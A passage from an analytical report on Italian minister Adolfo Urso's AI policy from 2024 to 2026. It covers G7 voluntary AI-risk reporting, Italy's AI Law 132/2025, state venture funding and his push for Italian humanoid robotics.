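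Fewer organisations had reported by the autumn. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November 2026, counts 31 reports between June and September. Organisations must report by 15 January 2027 to be included in the OECD's next full analysis. The new questions also cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, and that 20 of those 26 describe specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight say they assess the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, as well as the model.

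The G7 has also spread the code beyond its members, as Annex 3 proposed. Bogen and colleagues count 57 countries and one region in a "Friends Group" that supports the process. But in January 2026 organisations from 13 of those countries could not submit reports, because their governments had not joined the required OECD agreements or partnerships. Kenya and Nigeria were among the 13, even though the G7 had promised to include African countries.

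### Whether voluntary reporting changes what developers do

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Reporting Framework*, cites participants' feedback as evidence that reporting builds skills and coordination inside their organisations. Bogen and colleagues, who work mainly at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, also found that writing a report can help a company settle who is responsible for what and notice gaps. These benefits are plausible, but the evidence comes largely from organisations that chose to take part, and it does not show that they test their models more thoroughly than similar companies that did not.

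The reports do not settle the matter. Bogen and colleagues read the first 24, surveyed 110 people in the field and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies often failed to distinguish what they already did from what they planned, and they described safety tests without giving error rates or other results. Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have and linked to their own policy documents instead. This was partly due to the wording of the questions, many of which were only about whether an organisation did something. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to develop the framework submitted a report. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers has since joined Amazon's cloud business, so any bias would probably have softened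 these criticisms.

The 2026 revision fixed some of this. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI risks, describes the new version as an improvement but points out that a company can still complete it without naming any risk it faces or linking a safeguard to a risk. The study compares AI reporting with climate reporting, which also began as voluntary and inconsistent. When the United Kingdom made listed companies report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers.

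That comparison supports compulsory reporting more than it supports the G7's approach, and it may not fully apply even to compulsory AI reports. Investors can compare emissions in tonnes from year to year, but there is no equivalent unit for the risk of an AI model. Outside checks might therefore matter more for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have called for third-party auditing to make up for the weaknesses of voluntary self-governance, and Bogen and colleagues want companies to disclose which parts of their reports an independent auditor has reviewed.

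Defenders answer that the framework is meant to supplement the law. In the first reports, OECD staff saw a "cultural shift towards voluntary transparency" that adds to regulation. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter cite a mapping by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which found that 80% of the new questions are on topics that the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice also cover. Companies can therefore reuse their compliance work for the G7 report, which is public, unlike the Act's technical documentation.

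This is the better defence, but it gives the framework a smaller role. If a company reports what EU law already requires it to do, the report informs customers and researchers without necessarily changing the company's conduct. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) reports that organisations in the first round emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, which hints at this overlap. The framework could add more in countries with no comparable law, but there it also has no legal backing if a company answers vaguely.

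### Who deserves the credit

Urso has the strongest claim to credit for the work that began in Verona. The chip group started on the day he chaired. The presidency proposed the adoption report, and he saw it through at his meeting in Rome. The Hub was also his ministry's project, although UNDP shared the design work.

Urso had little to do with the reporting framework. Japan's presidency started the Hiroshima AI Process and produced the code. Butti's office, Italy's Department for Digital Transformation, says in *The G7 Tech and Digital Ministerial Meeting's Joint Statement* that it coordinated the working group that advanced the monitoring in 2024. The OECD then drafted and tested the questionnaire, which it still runs. Butti claimed only that Italy had "welcomed the invitation" of Japan and the other members and had contributed to developing and testing the pilot. Japanese organisations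 supplied nine of the first 24 reports, the most from any country, and none came from Italy.

Urso co-chaired the meeting that called for monitoring and has claimed little more than that. He told the senators in May 2024 that Italy's presidency was continuing the Hiroshima process, but he named the revived industry ministerial as his own ministry's part.

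## AI industrial policy and Italy's AI law, 2024 to 2026

On 14 May 2024 Urso told a Senate committee that work on AI safety and rules had begun, and that attention now had to turn to getting companies to adopt the technology. The committee's inquiry was about using AI to build and monitor roads, railways and ports, but Urso used the hearing to present his ministry's industrial programme. Lorenzo Basso, an opposition senator from Genoa, recalled the collapse of the city's Morandi bridge and asked how Italy might use such technology to keep its infrastructure safe, but Urso spoke mostly about chips, solar panels and wind power in his reply.

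### The programme of May 2024

Urso divided the programme into three levels. Research centres would turn applied industrial research into ideas and patents. Venture capital would help new companies grow out of that research. Incentives would then encourage existing companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, to adopt AI.

For research he described a "quadrilateral" of four northern cities:

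| City | Institution | Role in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Genoa | Italian Institute of Technology (IIT), with about 100 million euros a year | Basic research, alongside its work in robotics |
| Bologna | CINECA, which runs the Leonardo supercomputer | Computing power for training AI, and work on quantum technology |
| Turin | AI4Industry, a foundation now known as AI4I | Bringing AI into industries such as cars, aerospace, pharmaceuticals and finance |
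| Pavia | Chips-IT, a foundation for microelectronics | The hardware that AI runs on |

The institutions in Genoa and Bologna were already operating, and Chips-IT implemented an earlier law. The new part was the foundation in Turin, which Urso and two other ministers had inaugurated a few days before the hearing. He called it the missing element and the one closest to his ministry's work. He argued that a manufacturing economy gains little from developing AI for its own sake, and that Italy would fall behind its competitors and struggle to catch up if it did not use AI to modernise industries such as carmaking.

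Urso put the money for AI at 1.5 billion euros. Over a billion was to come through the venture capital arm of Cassa Depositi e Prestiti, a state-controlled investor, and nearly half a billion from other measures, including Italy's EU-funded recovery plan. The venture capital money was meant to solve what he called an unfortunate Italian problem, that too few companies emerge from the country's universities. Later in the hearing he said the government's AI bill directed the whole 1.5 billion, but by his own breakdown the bill accounted only for the venture capital money.

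A separate microelectronics fund held over three billion euros for a mix of incentives for companies to develop chip technology. Urso named Silicon Box, a Singapore-based chip company, as the latest to announce an investment in Italy, and expected more investments to take shape during 2024. The fund supports chipmaking of all kinds, so adding its three billion to the 1.5 billion would overstate Italy's planned AI spending.

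He also promised a bill on enabling technologies, such as AI and quantum computing, that other industries build on. The bill would link the research foundations, help them pass technology to companies and add incentives for adoption. It would also connect Italy to the European Commission's "AI factories", computing centres that offer processing time and services for start-ups. Urso said parliament would have to approve the bill by the end of 2024 because it was tied to the budget.

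### What Italy's AI law adds to the AI Act

Urso told the senators that the government's AI bill was already before parliament. The committee's chair answered that there was still no trace of it. The Senate first passed the bill on 20 March 2025, the Chamber of Deputies amended it in June, and it became Law 132 of 23 September 2025. This made Italy the first EU member state with a comprehensive AI law of its own, according to *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025), a memorandum by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

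Article 3 of Italy's AI law, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), states that the law creates no obligations for AI systems or general-purpose AI models beyond those in the EU's AI Act. A company that trains a large model therefore has the same duties in Italy as in any other member state.

Most of the additions concern people who use AI in their work:

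- A doctor may use AI for support, but the decision on treatment remains the doctor's, and patients have a right to know about the AI.
- Judges alone interpret the law, weigh the evidence and decide.
- Lawyers, accountants and other professionals may use AI only in a supporting role, and must tell clients in plain language which systems they use.
- In public offices a person remains solely responsible for any decision that AI helped to prepare.
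- Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI.

A lawyer might well regard the duty to inform clients as a new obligation. The most likely way to reconcile it with Article 3 is to read the article as covering duties attached to systems and models, whereas this duty concerns professional conduct. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI, but for that duty the law refers to an existing rule.

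Article 16 is the part of the law most closely related to the dispute over foundation models. It gave the government twelve months from the law's entry into force on 10 October 2025 to write rules on the use of data, algorithms and mathematical methods for training AI. The rules are to include compensation, injunctions and penalties, and may not go beyond the AI Act in the areas it covers. The prime minister and the justice minister, not Urso, propose them.

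### Who is in charge under the law

Two agencies supervise AI in Italy. ACN, the national cybersecurity agency, monitors the market, carries out inspections and imposes penalties. AgID, the digital agency, promotes AI and accredits the bodies that check whether systems conform to the rules. The Bank of Italy and the regulators for financial markets and insurance oversee their own sectors, and the data protection authority keeps its powers. These authorities do not supervise companies as makers of general-purpose models, because the European Commission does so directly.

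Butti's department still writes the national AI strategy. It must agree the text with ACN and AgID and consult three ministers: Urso on industrial policy and incentives, the university minister on research and higher education, and the defence minister on systems with both civilian and military uses. An interministerial committee that includes Urso then approves the strategy, at least once every two years.

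The law also set up a committee to coordinate the direction of public and state-funded bodies that work on AI, including foundations. The committee chooses which foundations it covers. The prime minister or a delegate chairs it, and Urso is one of several ministers on it. In 2024 he had wanted to link the foundations through his own bill, but the 2025 law gives a similar task to this committee, which he does not lead.

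MIMIT therefore gained influence over the strategy but not control of it. Its strongest policy tools are still incentives for companies and support for industrial projects, both of which it had before the law.

### The billion and the objections

The law authorises up to one billion euros of state-backed venture capital for companies in AI, cybersecurity and telecommunications, according to the OECD's *Italy AI Law 132/2025* (2026). On 19 June 2026, Urso said that the government had allocated "over a billion" to Italian start-ups through Cassa Depositi e Prestiti to help close Europe's gap with the United States, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported. That is more than the law's upper limit, which AI firms must share with the other two sectors, and he did not say how much start-ups had received. Urso had presented the money to senators in May 2024, but parliament did not authorise it until late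 2025, so the fund had less time to invest than his early announcement suggests.

The opposition Democratic Party objected that the law lacked funding and did too little to protect jobs and sensitive data. Its deputies voted against the bill when the Chamber passed it by 136 votes to 94, with five abstentions. They warned in *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (Deputati PD, 2025) that the law might be outdated from the start.

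The complaint about money is largely fair outside venture capital. The law requires public offices to train their staff and use AI responsibly, but within their existing budgets. The same condition applies to the new AI platform for health services and to an observatory on AI and work at the Labour Ministry. The new money that ministries do get can be very little, such as the Foreign Ministry's 300,000 euros a year for two years of experiments. The billion euros does not fill these gaps, because it is for buying shares in start-ups, not for training town hall staff or helping small factories pay for software.

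The law bans uses of AI that violate workers' dignity or privacy, and the observatory is to study the labour market and promote training. These measures are mostly principles and research, and they would not stop an employer from replacing staff with AI. That issue became more pressing once Urso began to promote robots.

### From adoption to robots, June to November 2026

At an industry award ceremony on 24 June 2026, Urso said that digitalisation across Italian industry was still low and that the use of AI remained below the European average, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Innovazione*. He said Italy was catching up but had a long way to go, and gave no figures. He hoped that other companies would copy the prize-winning firms, which is an inexpensive but slow way to spread a technology. Adoption was the third level of his 2024 programme, and two years later he was still describing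 it as a weakness.

On 25 August, at the annual Rimini Meeting, Urso announced a "business decree" for October that would cut red tape and invest in AI. *Urso al Meeting di Rimini rilancia* (2026) reported the announcement in Secolo d'Italia, a newspaper he once wrote for.

Three days later, he told an event in Puglia by video that China was building millions of humanoid robots, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported. He said Italy had to bring humanoids into its factories but make them in Italy and Europe, or it risked being "invaded" by Chinese ones. He planned to discuss how to do this with companies and trade unions. He also said that Italy had applied to host one of three European AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, and that he was confident the bid would succeed.

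He repeated the idea in Paris on 10 September, on the sidelines of a space summit. He said that Italy had the skills for a national humanoid project and that it would free the country from dependence on China.

On 1 October Urso visited Generative Bionics, a developer of humanoid robots, in Genoa with the heads of IIT and managers from the energy company Eni. He promised a support package for such firms, split between the business decree and the budget. He said he had told the EU's Competitiveness Council a week earlier that Italy would present a policy paper on advanced robotics with France and Germany, which were being brought in. The paper would call for European money, industrial partnerships and the certification of advanced models. According to the headline in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Innovazione*, Urso conceded that the contest in generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, was lost,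 but said the one in robotics could still be won.

This repeated the method of October 2023, but with a different aim. In Rome the ministers had supported a European consortium for foundation models. Three years later, Urso was looking for an area where Italy already had an industry. That is a sensible choice for a country with strong machine builders and no leading AI laboratory. It fits less well with the bid for a gigafactory, since the main reason to build a computing centre that large is to train large models.

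Later in October he returned to Turin. According to Minniti's *Il ministro Urso a Torino per l'IA* (2026), AI4I now has 14 research and engineering units, and its international calls for researchers have drawn nearly 500 applications. Urso called it "already a success story". The figures suggest that an institute founded in 2024 can attract researchers, but they give little indication of whether it is achieving its purpose of getting AI into factories. A better measure would be how many small firms have changed a production process with its help, and what they gained.

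During the visit he promised two measures in the next budget. Small and medium-sized firms would receive a voucher to help pay for using AI, and Transizione 5.0, the state's main incentive scheme for investment in new technology, would also cover cloud services. Most small firms rent AI over the internet rather than buy machines to run it, so a scheme that covers only equipment excludes the most common way to start using AI.

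Urso told industrialists in Verona on 26 October that he had wanted to include the cloud in the current version of the scheme, but that the decision was not up to one ministry, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Manovra*. He also wanted to make the three-year scheme permanent. A permanent scheme would probably help small firms more than a larger temporary one, because they could plan investments without rushing to meet a deadline.

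The business decree had become less certain by then. In an interview published on 25 October, *Adolfo Urso* (2026), il Giornale asked him whether the budget would absorb the decree. Urso listed what the budget would contain but did not answer the question. The vouchers and the cloud incentive were plans for a law that parliament had not yet passed. In 2024 he had promised the senators further incentives for adoption, to be passed that year.

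Urso's claims for Italian robotics grew stronger over the autumn. In August he called Italy a leader in Europe, and on 1 October one of the world's leaders. By 27 October he ranked it first in the world together with Germany, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese*. He did not say by what measure. In his most recent statement, an interview with the newspaper Il Giorno, he set a more modest goal, saying that Italy can become Europe's factory for advanced robotics, as Italpress' *Urso "L'Italia può diventare la fabbrica della robotica avanzata in Europa"* (2026) reported on 15 November.

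### Technological sovereignty

For Urso, technological sovereignty seems to mean the ability to make important technologies in Italy, or at least in Europe, so that no foreign supplier can dictate terms. In 2024 he spoke of European "strategic autonomy" and of Italy as a country that should produce digital technology as well as use it. In 2026 he mostly applied the idea to robots and to China.

Under Article 5 of Italy's AI law, public authorities must promote AI to increase the country's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty", within the European strategy. When public bodies buy AI through official purchasing platforms, they may, within the limits of competition law, favour suppliers that keep strategic data and its backups in data centres in Italy.

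Both approaches can leave Italy dependent on foreign technology. If an American company stores data in Milan, the buyer still depends on that company for the model. A humanoid assembled in Genoa may likewise run on a foreign model and foreign chips, particularly if Urso has given up on generative AI, as the headline from Genoa suggests. The best counterargument is that robot makers, unlike chatbot makers, gain data from real factories, and Italy has many factories. Italy could then specialise in the software that controls movement and buy the rest, though this would be a narrower kind of sovereignty than freedom from dependence.

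### The human-centred approach

The meaning of "human-centred" has changed since the government first used the term. In May 2024 Urso used it to describe the AI Act's protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The national law makes it a rule that a doctor, judge or official must make the final decision.

In August 2026 Urso called Italy the country of the "humanism of work" and said that AI should make companies more competitive for the benefit of workers and the welfare system. He also cited Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical on keeping the human person at the centre, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported.

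He has yet to explain what this would mean in a factory. He said that Chinese humanoids already replace human labour, and an Italian humanoid doing the same job would replace the same worker. Where the robot is made determines who earns the profit and pays the taxes, which could help fund the welfare state, but not who keeps a job. Rules on retraining or on sharing the gains could give the phrase some practical meaning, and the talks he proposed with unions would be the natural place to agree them.

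### Advanced models and risk

Urso still mentioned risk, but much more briefly than at Bletchley Park, where he had called for binding rules. In May 2024 he made it part of an argument about competitiveness, telling senators that other countries might copy the AI Act after "adverse events" caused by AI, which he hoped were unlikely, and that Europe would then have a head start.

In Paris in September 2026, Urso said that Italy had to avert the risks "as we have also done" with the national law, in line with the EU's regulation, while developing the opportunities. He then turned immediately to robots, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. The national law does not justify his claim, because it adds nothing to the AI Act for the most advanced models. Any protection Italians have against those models comes from the EU.

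In Genoa, Urso proposed certifying advanced models, by which he probably meant models of robot, since he raised it as part of a policy for robotics. The proposal was therefore probably not a return to his earlier position. Certifying a robot that works beside people is worthwhile, but it tests whether a particular machine is safe in its job, whereas at Bletchley he had worried about systems with abilities that even their developers had not expected.

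Short agency reports from trade events don't show everything a minister thinks, and an industry minister has good reason to talk about industry. But Urso has had chances to return to the subject, and in Paris he spoke as if the law had already dealt with it.
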